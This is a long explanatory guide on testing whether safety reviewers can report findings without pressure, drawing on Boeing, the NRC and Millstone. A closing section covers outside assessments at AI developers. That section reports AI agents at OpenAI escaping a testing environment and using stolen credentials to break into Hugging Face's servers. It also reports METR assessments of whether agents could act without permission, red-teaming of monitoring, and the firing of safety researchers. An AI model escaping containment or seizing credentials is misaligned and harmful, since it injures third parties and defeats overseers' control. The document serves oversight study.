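Four months later, the FAA (2025) proposed fines of $3,139,319 for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. Most of the announcement concerned production quality, including the panel that blew out of a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024. The FAA also found that a unit member had determined that a 737 MAX did not comply with the standards, and that a Boeing employee outside the unit pressed the member to sign it off anyway so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. According to Michigan Public (2025), Boeing said it was reviewing the proposed penalty and pointed to the safety and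 quality plan it had introduced in 2024 under FAA oversight. No final outcome appears to be public.

All of these violations occurred during the expert panel's year of work. One incident shows that pressure still occurred after the reorganisation, though not that it was common. It is also evidence that the unit member reached an independent conclusion and that the FAA eventually learned of the pressure.

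Boeing has since regained authority that it lost after the crashes. Each finished aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate as its final approval. The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing these certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued them in alternate weeks. On 17 July 2026, the FAA (2026) announced that Boeing could issue them for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft from 20 July, because it had found comparable production quality in Boeing's weeks and the FAA's weeks over eight months of data.

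Unlike a survey, the comparison doesn't depend on employees being candid. If unit members had been passing defective aircraft under pressure, later inspections might have found more problems in the aircraft from Boeing's weeks. However, everyone involved knew that the FAA was watching, and pressure on a few aircraft might not have changed the averages. The comparison also doesn't test the engineers who approve designs, whose mistakes can affect every aircraft of a type.

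### Keeping the answers anonymous

A survey is useful mainly because anonymity can make people more candid. In the earlier example of a 30-person team with three pressured members, interviewing everyone had an 87.5% chance of revealing at least one case if the candour rate was 50%. If anonymity raises that rate to 80% and everyone responds, the chance is over 99%.

Employees have to believe that the survey is anonymous, though. The expert panel found that Boeing staff distrusted the anonymity of Speak Up, the company's internal reporting portal. Employees will probably also doubt the anonymity of a survey if their employer sends each of them a personal link, because the company could record who used which link.

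A shared link avoids this, but it lets one person answer several times, and a manager can fill in a few favourable forms. In a team that works in one building, the tester can put single-use codes in identical sealed envelopes and let each person take one from a box. Each person can then answer only once, and nobody knows who has which code. An outside firm should hold the raw answers, under a contract that stops the company from seeing them.

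Background questions can also identify respondents. Integrity Lab asked how much time people spent on FAA work, and its questionnaire suggested that Boeing was also compiling trends by location and job function. A reader who commented under Aviation Week's article suspected that the company was trying to identify who had reported interference. There is no evidence of that, but the worry is understandable. Six sites, ten job functions and four bands of working time would produce 240 combinations, with an average of about three respondents in each. The tester should ask only for details they plan to use, which may mean none in a team of 30.

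#### Minimum group size

The tester should decide before the survey not to publish results for small groups, for example any with fewer than ten respondents. Readers may still be able to work out a withheld result by subtracting published figures. Suppose the tester publishes the overall result, that six of 30 respondents reported pressure, and the results for team A (three of 12) and team B (one of 13), but withholds team C's because it has only five respondents. Readers can work out that two of those five reported pressure. The tester should instead combine teams B and C and report three of 18.

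A minimum group size does not hide individual answers if everyone in the group gives the same answer, which the NRC worried would happen with its dissenters. In that case, the tester should publish only the result for a larger group. Written comments need the same care as interview accounts.

For a very sensitive question, a large unit can use randomised response. Each person privately tosses a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. A single "yes" doesn't show whether that person's truthful answer is "yes", but the tester can still estimate the overall share. If 57% answer "yes", about 50 percentage points come from the coin, and the other seven come from the half who answered truthfully, so the true share is about 14%. The coin tosses make the estimate less precise. With 700 respondents the margin of error is about seven points either way, and with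 30 it is about 35, which makes the result useless.

### Wording the questions

The survey question "Have you experienced interference?" leaves each respondent to decide what counts. Some Boeing employees told the expert panel that people perceived heated arguments about compliance between unit members and company engineers as interference. Other respondents may count only threats. A better question describes the behaviour: "In the past 12 months, has anyone asked you to change, delay or drop a finding without giving you new evidence?"

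Without the time limit, some people will report an event from years ago. Someone pressured in 2018 could truthfully have answered "yes" to a question without one in both 2019 and 2022, even if their managers had completely changed by 2022. The tester can ask about earlier years separately, which also helps show whether things have improved.

Each question should cover one thing. The figure from 2016, as reported, combined worries about interference with worries about the consequences of reporting it, and nobody can tell how many people had only one of them. A short survey for a review team could ask separately whether the respondent has:

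- come under pressure to change a finding in the past 12 months;
- seen it happen to a colleague;
- kept a finding to themselves, and for what reason;
- reported pressure, and what happened next;
- any fear of retaliation for reporting it now.

As with the NRC's staff surveys, the tester cannot count cases from the answers about colleagues. Every question should include "prefer not to say" as an option. If 2% choose it for a question about workload and 15% for one about pressure, some people probably had something to report but did not trust the survey.

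The tester also can't ask anonymous respondents for details. The last page of the form can list the tester's phone number and a separate contact form that isn't linked to the answers, so anyone willing to describe an incident can arrange an interview.

### Repeating the survey

A single survey can't show whether conditions are improving. The FAA's 2022 draft guidance included an annual survey of unit members, meant to find interference that did not show up in the formal reporting channels. Results from different years are comparable only if the questions stay the same. Boeing's survey provider and questions both changed between 2019 and 2022, so part of the fall from about 40% to 14% may be due to the new survey. When a question has to change, the tester can measure the effect of the wording by giving the old version to a random half of the staff and the new version to the other half for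 one year.

Staff turnover can also produce a false improvement. Suppose 400 of 1,000 unit members say they have been pressured at some point at the company. Over the next three years, 200 of them leave, along with 100 others, and 300 newcomers who have never been pressured take their places. The figure falls from 40% to 20% even if none of the managers has changed. Many experienced Boeing staff left or retired during the pandemic, which fell between the company's two surveys. Asking about the past 12 months reduces this problem, and so does asking how long people have been in the unit, if the groups are large enough. The tester should also send the questions to those who have left.

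In a small team, a few changed answers can look like a trend. If nine of 30 reviewers report pressure one year and six the next, a difference of only three answers lowers the figure from 30% to 20%. The tester should wait for a third survey before calling this progress, and meanwhile check whether the records show fewer disputed findings.

Staff who never hear what happened to their answers may not answer the next survey. The expert panel recommended that Boeing's leaders receive survey results promptly and report regularly on what they have done about them. Tom Galantowicz, who led Boeing's unit in 2022, admitted that the company had not done enough to tell unit members how it responded when someone raised a concern. The tester can share the main results with the whole team the same day managers receive them, which also makes it harder for a manager to soften them first.

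## Reaching a finding and acting on it

Records, interviews and surveys rarely agree completely, because each misses different cases. The tester should therefore ask what kind of workplace would produce all of the results together, rather than average them.

| Pattern | Most likely reading | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Clean records, fearful interviews | Managers apply pressure in person, or staff no longer record serious concerns | Whether the number of logged concerns fell after a particular event |
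| Many complaints, prompt fixes | Staff expect the company to act on what they report | Whether serious concerns get the same treatment as minor ones |
| Softened findings in the records, contented interviews | Staff regard the practice as normal, or someone coached them | What former staff remember |
| Calm interviews, reports of pressure in the survey | Staff trust the anonymous form more than the interviewer | Whether the survey question also covered ordinary disagreement |
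| One fearful team, contented colleagues elsewhere | A local problem, often with one manager | What people who recently left that team say |

Some results that seem to conflict are consistent. Suppose that six of 30 reviewers report pressure in the survey, two describe it in interviews, and the files contain traces of one case. All three results could be right if only two of the six pressured reviewers were candid with the interviewer and only one of the six cases left a document. The tester should publish all three numbers, because each is based on different evidence.

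If sources conflict about a single incident, the tester should usually rely on dated documents for what happened and on the reviewer's account for why they stayed silent afterwards.

### What a clean result is worth

Suppose that, before starting, the tester believes there is a 30% chance that managers have put undue pressure on a review team. Of 100 such teams, 30 would have a problem. Ten interviews with a detection probability of 43% would reveal it in about 13 of them and miss it in 17. The 70 teams without a problem would also produce clean results, so 17 of the 87 clean results would be wrong:

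0.30 × 0.57 / (0.30 × 0.57 + 0.70) = 0.196

The clean result has lowered the tester's belief from 30% to only about 20%.

A better test changes this considerably. Interviewing the whole team of 30, at a candour rate of one half, misses the pressure 12.5% of the time. Adding a records check that independently misses it half the time reduces this to about 6%, a detection probability of 94%. A clean result then lowers the 30% to about 2.5%. But the two methods may not be independent, because pressure that leaves no trace in the records may also be the kind that people are most afraid to discuss. In that case, the combined test is weaker.

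The starting belief is a judgement, so the tester should show what follows from others.

| Belief before the test | After a clean result, 43% detection | After a clean result, 94% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 0.7% |
| 30% | 20% | 2.5% |
| 60% | 46% | 8% |

These figures assume that anyone who reports undue pressure has experienced it, but grievances and honest disagreements can lead to mistaken complaints. Suppose that every team has a 20% chance of producing a mistaken complaint, whether or not it is under pressure. A result with no complaints is as informative as before, because the 80% chance of no mistaken complaint applies equally to both kinds of team. But a complaint no longer proves that there is pressure, because ten interviews would now produce at least one complaint in a fifth of the teams without pressure, as well as in slightly more than half of the teams with it. Hearing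 a complaint therefore raises the tester's estimated probability of pressure from 30% to about 54%.

That is too uncertain to publish as a finding, so the tester looks for a document that supports the complaint. If testers find such documents for 60% of teams under pressure and only 5% of the others, finding one raises the tester's belief that the team was under pressure to about 93%. Searching and finding nothing lowers it to about 33%, close to where it started.

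### Wording the finding

"We found no pressure" describes the result of a test. "There is none" is a claim about the company, and no test that depends on people's willingness to talk can establish it. A company that wants to publicise a good result will be tempted to turn the first into the second, so the tester should put the limits next to the result, for example:

> We interviewed all 30 current reviewers and nine of the 20 who left. We also read all 40 concerns that could have delayed a release between January 2025 and June 2026. We found no case of undue pressure. The company refused to give us its chat messages. If managers had pressured three of the current reviewers, and each of those reviewers had an even chance of telling us, we would have had about a seven-in-eight chance of hearing of at least one case.

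Readers can see from this which people and months the finding covers. Those who disagree with the assumption about candour can work out their own figure.

The tester should list each refusal of evidence with the date of the request and the company's reason. A refusal also affects the verdicts on the claims that the tester wrote down at the start. If the company withheld the messages that contain the only evidence on whether product managers influence severity ratings, the verdict on that claim is "could not determine", even if everything else looked good.

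The tester can be confident that an incident happened without knowing how common such incidents are. For example, an email and a witness's account may make the tester nearly certain that a manager pressed a reviewer to drop a finding in March, but give little idea whether it happened to anyone else. The report should rate confidence in each claim separately and explain what evidence each rating requires.

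### Chilling effect letters and confirmatory orders

A private tester can do little more than report, but a regulator can make the company respond. According to Sieracki and Thompson's *Safety Culture Oversight*, the NRC may ask a company for information or send inspectors if it suspects a chilled work environment. It may send a chilling effect letter if it concludes that the environment is chilled and doubts that the company is aware of the problem or doing enough about it. It bases these decisions partly on the number and nature of the allegations it has received.

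The letter is public, so employees can see that the regulator has noticed the problem. The company has to reply with its planned corrective actions, which the NRC then reviews or inspects. In a useful reply, the company would name the groups affected, explain what made them afraid, and give inspectors a date and a measure for judging whether the fear has gone. If the company promises only a training course, inspectors can verify little except attendance.

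The NRC once considered using these letters more narrowly. In *Reassessment of the NRC's Program for Protecting Allegers Against Retaliation*, Lieberman, Greeves and colleagues (1994) recommended that the agency normally send them only when a company contested a Labor Department finding of discrimination and had not adopted a holding period for the employee. They also urged the NRC to follow up on companies' replies. Today, one letter is enough for the NRC to record a "theme" in a plant's regular assessment, and a theme that persists can become a formal issue, according to *Safety Culture in the ROP*, an NRC training text on its Reactor Oversight Process.

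A confirmatory order is legally binding. It can follow mediation over discrimination or other wrongdoing, in which the company and the NRC agree on what the company will do. The NRC writes the agreement into the order, which becomes part of the conditions under which the plant operates. The company must complete the actions before the plant can return to column 1 of the action matrix, where plants are inspected least. A company that has agreed to the terms is less likely to dispute them later. But the company also helps choose its own remedy, and may prefer actions that are easy to complete.

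### Independent oversight at Millstone

The NRC can also impose an order without the company's agreement. By the end of March 1996, Northeast Nuclear Energy Company had shut down all three reactors at its Millstone plant because of design and operating problems. The NRC's *Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight of Northeast Nuclear Energy Company* (1996) explains that the agency had been receiving an average of 42 allegations a year about the plant, a sign that the company's own channels for concerns were not working. Internal studies since 1991 had found that managers tended to punish employees who raised safety concerns, but the company had not properly carried out the studies' recommendations.

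Before restarting any reactor, the company had to produce a plan for handling concerns and preventing retaliation, and hire an outside overseer. The order set these terms:

- The NRC had to approve the overseer and its plan of work.
- Nobody on the overseer's team could have had direct involvement in the activities it would oversee.
- The team had unrestricted access to the site once its members had cleared the NRC's access checks.
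- The overseer had to report at least quarterly to the NRC and the company at the same time, and the company had to respond to every recommendation.
- If an employee would not take a safety concern to either the company or the NRC, the overseer had to pass it to the NRC. It could protect the employee's identity from others but not from the NRC.

Because the overseer reported to the company and the NRC at the same time, the company could not negotiate over a draft before the NRC saw it. The rule on identities probably discouraged employees who distrusted the NRC from confiding in the overseer.

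#### What the overseer and the company measured

The overseer was a firm called Little Harbor Consultants. Callan (1998), in *Selected Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station Unit 3*, explains that the firm described an ideal safety culture in 12 attributes and compared the plant with them. It held structured interviews with employees in the summer of 1997 and again in February 1998, observed daily work, and evaluated the programmes for handling concerns and correcting problems. NRC staff checked both the overseer and the company. They watched Little Harbor at work, sent a team to evaluate it, and read 18 of the company's case files themselves.

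The company kept its own measures, some of which were better evidence than others.

| Measure | Earlier value | Later value | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' ratings of their leaders, from 1 to 8 | 4.71 (November 1996) | 5.80 (November 1997) | The company ran the survey, and nearly all the rise came in the first seven months |
| Problem areas in the organisation | 33 (mid-1997) | 9 (March 1998) | The company had stopped counting problems that it caught early |
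| Staff handling employees' concerns | 3 or 4 (before the order) | About 25 (April 1998) | It shows effort and not results |

NRC staff noticed that the company had changed how it counted problem areas. They accepted the new policy but warned that the count might no longer be a useful indicator. A tester who had seen only the fall from 33 to nine would have overestimated the improvement.

Problems continued while the overseer was there. In the summer of 1997, the company took action against two contractors in its motor-operated valve department, then later reversed it as inappropriate. The company then set up a board of senior managers to review reprimands, suspensions, demotions and dismissals before they took effect. The NRC later decided not to create a similar panel for its own staff.

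#### What ended the order

The oversight was to last until the company's performance showed that it had corrected the conditions behind the order. The NRC allowed one reactor, Unit 3, to restart in June 1998 but kept Little Harbor in place to see whether the improvements lasted once the plant was running again.

In January 1999, *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight of Northeast Nuclear Energy Company* (Travers, 1999) recommended ending the oversight because the company had sustained its performance for seven months with little involvement from Little Harbor. NRC staff had visited about every three weeks and carried out two evaluations lasting a week each, and allegations to the agency had fallen substantially over four or five months. Surveys and interviews indicated that the great majority of employees would raise concerns. Travers still saw "some fragility" in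 the arrangements, with a reorganisation under way. *Commissioner Diaz' Comments on SECY-99-010* (Diaz, 1999) agreed that the company had demonstrated its improvement. The NRC lifted the order on condition that the company continue to use Little Harbor, and sent its own inspectors to follow up.

That condition created a difficulty because Little Harbor's contract barred it from working for any Northeast Utilities plant for 12 months after the order closed. The ban was meant to keep the firm from flattering the company in the hope of more work. Little Harbor told a public meeting on 24 November 1998 that it would support an end to its role. On 9 December the company wrote that it intended to keep hiring the firm, which meant changing the contract. NRC staff did not object, because they considered Little Harbor's work independent and critical, and several local people wanted it to stay. But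 a ban gives little protection if the parties can lift it as soon as it matters. The dates don't show that the prospect of more work influenced Little Harbor's opinion, though a tester would want to know when the two sides first discussed further work.

There were other reasons for doubt. NRC chairman Shirley Jackson acknowledged at the *Meeting on Status of Third Party Oversight of Millstone Station* (1999) that critics accused the agency of trying to whitewash the harassment of employees. She had just ordered a response to an inspector general's report on how NRC staff had handled harassment complaints at the plant. Travers also did not expect the NRC to issue its enforcement action in the case of the two valve contractors until the commissioners had considered his recommendation. The company told the same meeting that 84.7% of respondents to its latest culture survey saw a healthy environment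 for raising concerns, so about 15% did not.

The Day's *Millstone's 2020 safety performance reviewed by Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2021) reports three allegations about the plant in 2020, no more than the industry average. This is far below the earlier 42 a year and consistent with lasting improvement. But the plant had a different owner by then and one fewer reactor, and a low count could also mean that people were not reporting their concerns.

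### Whether the assessments predict trouble

In 2022, an NRC team reviewed the agency's safety culture programme from 2007 to 2021. McKenna (2023) reported the results in *Results of the Safety Culture Program Effectiveness Review*. When NRC inspectors find a shortcoming, they usually tag it with the behaviour that contributed most to it, such as poor decision-making or failure to correct a known problem. The team checked whether column 1 plants with many tags did worse the following year.

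| Tags in one year | Share of plants that needed more oversight the next year |
|---|---|
| 14 or more for human performance | 42% |
| Fewer than 14 for human performance | 18% |
| 6 or more for finding and fixing problems | 43% |
| Fewer than 6 for finding and fixing problems | 17% |

A plant with many tags was therefore about two and a half times as likely to get worse. This has limited use as a warning, because more than half of the flagged plants stayed in column 1. The thresholds also flag only about the worst tenth of plants, so they would have caught roughly one in five of those that later needed more oversight.

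The correlation may also be weaker evidence about culture than it seems. Inspectors tag about 80% of minor findings, so a plant with many tags is largely a plant with many findings, and a serious finding there the next year would not be surprising. To separate the effect of tags from that of findings, the team would have had to compare plants with similar numbers of findings but different numbers of tags. The inspectors' opinions may also influence the outcome. The team suggested that awareness of a weak culture might affect whether the NRC sends a special inspection after an event.

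For someone testing independence, the main limitation is that the tag for an environment where staff fear raising concerns was used only three times in the 15 years. The strongest correlations were with tags on technical findings, so they do not show that interviews or surveys about fear can predict an accident. A 2014 NRC review had found no correlation between a plant's performance and the formal issues the agency opened based on such tags.

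#### The case studies

Five plants had a full NRC safety culture assessment under the column 4 procedure after 2006. Each assessment found several weaknesses that had contributed to the plant's decline, and none of the five plants returned to column 3 or 4 afterwards. The team partly credited the assessments for this. But all five also received intensive inspection and made many repairs, and plants chosen at their worst moment tend to improve anyway. The warning signs the team saw in the earlier records are also easier to recognise once the outcome is known.

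A comparison of four other plants is more informative. Two entered column 3 after the NRC had identified persistent weaknesses in 2008. Inspectors accepted the companies' explanations and did not assess the culture themselves. Both plants were back in column 3 in 2010 and under the most intensive forms of oversight by 2011. The other two entered column 3 in 2010 and 2012 without such a history, and neither went beyond column 2 in the decade after it recovered. Four plants are too few to prove much, but the contrast suggests that a company's own account deserves less trust when the company has a record of similar problems. The calculation above leads to the same conclusion, since a higher starting belief calls for a stronger test.

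Such checks can also miss a problem entirely. An NRC task force concluded in 2002 that the agency's inspections of employee concerns programmes had not identified existing problems at Davis-Besse.

#### What the team recommended

The team rated the programme highly effective for plants in column 4, mostly effective in column 3 and only partly effective in columns 1 and 2, where it could spot weaknesses but often failed to get companies to act. It worked best after performance had declined. The programme had also become less sensitive. The NRC raised the threshold for a formal issue in 2015, and the number of minor findings then fell by almost 75% by 2020, mainly because the agency had changed how it screened them. No plant has had a formal issue for human performance or problem-solving since.

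The team recommended letting the NRC independently assess the safety culture of column 2 plants, training inspectors better, and extending procedure 93100, which covers only fear of raising concerns, to all of safety culture. One option was to assess every plant every two or three years, with each assessment taking 60 to 80 inspection hours. NRC regional managers and division directors suggested a less demanding alternative, in which managers would discuss signs of weakness with companies after each quarterly review.

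Some NRC staff disagreed with the premise, because they thought that plants had improved over 20 years and oversight of culture did not need strengthening, or that the agency had been right to reserve intensive assessment for plants with more serious findings. The NRC's own analysis did not support the first view, because the agency could not readily attribute the drop in findings to better performance.

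### The objection that these judgements are subjective

Inspectors can measure a valve's leak rate, but two inspectors who listen to the same employee may disagree about whether the employee is afraid. The NRC's commissioners took this objection seriously in 2004, when they rejected a systematic inspection of safety culture and told staff not to survey plant employees but to develop tools based on more objective findings. Ten years earlier, Lieberman and colleagues had recommended that the NRC develop its own survey to assess whether employees felt free to raise concerns.

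Relying on inspection findings still requires judgement, because an inspector has to decide which behaviour mainly caused each shortcoming. The proportion of findings with a tag has stayed near 80% for 15 years. The review team took this as a sign that inspectors understand the system, but inspectors who tagged by habit would be just as consistent. The NRC bases its conclusions about a plant's culture on assessments by qualified staff, not on the number of tags.

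A tester can measure how subjective the judgements are. Suppose two assessors separately read 40 accounts of disputes, each labels eight as undue pressure, and they agree on 34 of the 40. That is 85% agreement, but they would agree on 68% by chance if each picked eight at random (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, is the share of the possible improvement over chance that they achieved:

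(0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.53

The two assessors agreed only moderately. Of the 11 accounts that at least one assessor classified as pressure, both classified only five that way. The tester should rely mainly on those five, have the assessors discuss the other six, and publish the level of agreement from before that discussion.

Companies can also object that they may be blamed for a fear that no manager meant to cause. The NRC responds by matching the consequence to the evidence. Employees' perceptions can be enough for the NRC to send a letter asking the company to act, but a penalty for retaliation requires evidence that the employer harmed someone for raising a concern.

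## What outside assessors have been allowed to ask at AI developers

At Millstone, an order gave the overseer's team unrestricted access to the site and required its reports to go to the regulator and the company at the same time. Outside assessors at AI developers have had to negotiate with the companies over what the assessors can see, whom they can talk to and what they can publish. In 2026 several developers gave them more access than before, including some contact with staff.

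Much of this work involved METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI systems. The assessors wanted to know what the models could do and whether the companies' safeguards would hold. None of the engagements was designed to test whether a developer's safety staff can report a finding without pressure, but the terms of access are relevant because anyone testing reviewers' independence would probably have to start from similar ones.

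### METR's questionnaire and its three weeks at Anthropic

Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR assessed the risk from AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It wanted to know whether such agents could start operating without anyone's knowledge or permission, and how hard they would be to stop. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the reasoning the models write out as they work. The companies also supplied a wide range of unpublished information on how they used and monitored AI, partly by answering a questionnaire.

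A questionnaire answered on a company's behalf gives the company's position. If METR had asked whether safety staff could delay a release, it would have received a written claim. A test of independence starts with such a claim, but METR would still have had to check whether it was true.

METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then approved which of its unpublished information METR could disclose. No company had the right to approve the public report, and METR considered this a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements. The companies received a draft one week before planned publication, and METR made minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

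Any company could also leave the exercise silently, for any reason, until it had approved the release of its information. Readers therefore cannot tell whether companies beyond the four in the public report took part and left after seeing their private reports. The companies could redact or anonymise unpublished information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it admitted was subjective.

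METR openly acknowledged needing good relations with the companies. It set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions, sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. A reader commented under the report that METR needs the relationship more than the companies need the evaluation. These compromises may do little harm to an assessment of what AI agents can do, but they would do much more harm to a test of independence, because its important findings are unflattering almost by definition and may at first rest on one or two people's accounts.

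METR also spent three weeks inside Anthropic in early 2026 on a red-teaming exercise, a deliberate search for ways to defeat a safeguard. An Anthropic employee initiated this collaboration separately from the questionnaire, and METR published some of the findings for the first time in its report on the four companies. A visit like this allows more informal conversation than a questionnaire does. But an employee who mentions that a manager softened a report has received no promise of confidentiality, and a visitor who is there to attack a monitoring system may have no authority to follow up. The visitor also mostly meets people whose work touches the exercise, and those people's opinions may not be typical.

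An assessor's freedom to publish in one engagement does not carry over to the next. In June 2026, METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, for which OpenAI had updated its answers to the questionnaire. METR (2026) explained in a note at the top that it had worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the post because METR had received sensitive information. OpenAI therefore had a veto over this evaluation, though it had none over the report on the four companies. A tester of independence should put a similar note at the top of any report so that readers know what restrictions applied.

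### A survey of 16 staff

METR also reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which the company's judgement of its models' capabilities rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Although the survey was about models rather than working conditions, the employees' opinions were the safety evidence, so their freedom to give an unwelcome answer matters as much as an inspector's freedom to reject a weld. It would be unwelcome to hear that a model had reached a level of capability that calls for stricter precautions, because those precautions cost money and may delay a launch.

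A survey of 16 people also leaves room for a lot of disagreement among everyone else. If a company picked 16 respondents at random from a large workforce and all of them said a model falls short of some level, up to about 17% of the workforce could still disagree, by the same calculation as for clean records (0.83¹⁶ is about 5%). A company has good reason to ask the people who use the model most instead, but then the result depends partly on who chose them.

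To rely on a survey like this, an outside reviewer needs to know who ran it, how they chose the respondents and whether managers could see individual answers. Removing names does little to keep 16 colleagues anonymous. Some companies may prefer named answers so that they can ask people to clarify what they meant, but if they follow up only on the worrying answers, only the people who gave those answers have to defend themselves.

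A reviewer can check for this by asking for the first answers as well as the final ones. If three of 16 people first said that the model had reached the level, and none said so after talking with the survey's organisers, the reviewer should ask each of the three what changed their mind. They may have misread the question. A reviewer who receives only the totals can judge whether the company's conclusion follows from them, but to check the answers, they would have to talk to the respondents in private or put the same question to a new group.

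### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) explains that the agents were looking for information they needed for a task. OpenAI brought in METR, which spent six days at the company with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI let them examine internal records about the attack. Their report, released in late August, showed the scale of the attack and how badly the agents had behaved. The investigators called their work "brief", and many people in the field then asked for outside evaluators to have more access.

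The investigation was meant to reconstruct what the agents did. An investigator testing independence would have asked different questions, such as whether anyone on the safety staff had warned that the testing environment might not contain the agents, and who decided how to respond. Six eight-hour days give one investigator 48 hours. That is near the low end of the NRC's 40 to 80 hours for following up a concern about a plant's work environment, which doesn't include reconstructing a cyberattack.

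The investigators' main technical contact was Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI. Outside investigators need an employee who knows where the records are, but this puts the employee in a difficult position, because managers know who helped explain the records if the report embarrasses the company.

### The dismissal of three researchers

About a month after the report came out, OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Balesni had also helped investigate the attack. OpenAI confirmed on 1 October that it had dismissed three people but did not name them. AFP's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* quotes the company's statement that an investigation had confirmed they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

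OpenAI later told NPR that the three had violated its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns. A research leader wrote to staff that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns, and that it strongly agreed with the recommendations the three had made in a letter to its safety leadership. OpenAI gave no further details of the violations.

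The researchers published the letter on 8 October with their accounts of what had happened. Korbak and Balesni both reported that the reason OpenAI gave was their contact with outside safety organisations, while Wang reported a different reason.

| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports hearing | The researcher's answer | Records that could help to settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and nobody told him what he had done wrong | His instructions for the investigation and his messages to METR |
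| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property | The material he sent out, compared with the originals |
| Wang | Accessing an executive's email | She had once needed the access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it | Access logs and her requests to the IT department |

Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* adds details from the letter, in which the three wrote that they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives, and that Wang had told an executive when she accidentally opened a sensitive email. They also denied being the source of a press report about OpenAI's new model designs. The letter also defends Balesni on the grounds that he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, in work that involved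 several companies.

In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that he had been warning for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. He believes OpenAI dismissed him for those warnings, not for the reason it gave him. He also wrote that the company gave its reason only orally and that a security guard walked him out of the building.

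The researchers have made specific statements that OpenAI's records could contradict, while OpenAI has only named a type of misconduct. This doesn't prove that the researchers are right, because an employer can have legal and ethical reasons for not discussing a dismissal in public. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepts this, although he doubts OpenAI's account and, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, says he thinks most outsiders who discussed the case believe the researchers. But those reasons hardly prevent OpenAI from telling the three researchers what it accuses them of, and Balesni has publicly invited the company to write to them with any specific complaint.

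#### Was it retaliation?

Three of the four facts the NRC looks for before investigating retaliation are fairly easy to establish. The researchers had raised concerns, and they lost their jobs. OpenAI's managers very likely knew about the concerns, because all three researchers had been posting about them in September. Balesni had written that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans, and Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did.

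Only the fourth fact, whether the concerns were at least part of the reason, is in dispute. Korbak's post can support either side. He added that he was very happy to be allowed to say such a thing, which suggests that OpenAI tolerated open criticism, at least on 11 September, but about three weeks later he no longer worked there.

An investigator would want to know when OpenAI began its internal inquiry and what prompted it. An initial automatic alert about shared files would support OpenAI's account, while a manager's request to search the researchers' messages after an argument about monitoring would support theirs. The investigator should also look at how OpenAI treated other employees who mishandled similar information but had not criticised the company. It is possible, though neither side has proposed it, that the researchers broke a rule and that OpenAI would have given a less troublesome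 employee a warning.

The written rules on outside contact in force during the summer are particularly important for Korbak and Balesni. The letter asks OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. If the rules were vague, the researchers could have broken them in good faith, and OpenAI could have applied them selectively.

#### The effect on colleagues

Whichever account is true, colleagues may become less willing to talk to outsiders, because they cannot see the evidence against the three. The researchers wrote that the dismissals, and the way the company talked about them, had made former colleagues afraid to speak. The researchers are not neutral witnesses, and they no longer work at the company. Still, an employee deciding whether to tell METR about a suppressed finding knows that two people who dealt with outside assessors have lost their jobs, and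 that both say the company gave those contacts as the reason. If that cut the candour rate from 50% to 20%, the probability of detection in the earlier example, a team of 30 with three pressured members, would fall from 87.5% to 49%, even if everyone were interviewed.

In 1996, the NRC recommended telling colleagues in such cases why the action was not retaliation. The published parts of OpenAI's memo explain the dismissals only in general terms.

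Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that 20 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect whistleblowers and to keep the company's pause on models in place until independent oversight exists.

### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

The letter's first recommendation was that OpenAI keep its promise to bring outside assessors into the company and not use the dismissals as an excuse to withdraw. Altman had made the promise on 12 September, after Anthropic made a similar one, and had spoken of "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations for a first phase of embedded assessments, in which outsiders work inside a developer with access to its systems, records and staff.

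ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists the firms' tasks. Apollo Research will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, and will also assess the company's monitoring. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of its models, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. All of these tasks concern the models and the safeguards around them, so none of the firms is assigned to find out whether OpenAI's safety staff can speak freely.

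In an announcement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI offers outside assessors access to some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs. These include source code, training data, monitoring systems, documentation and discussions with the staff responsible for the work. METR can set its own priorities within the training run and access agreed with OpenAI, though the agreement on its second assessment is only preliminary.

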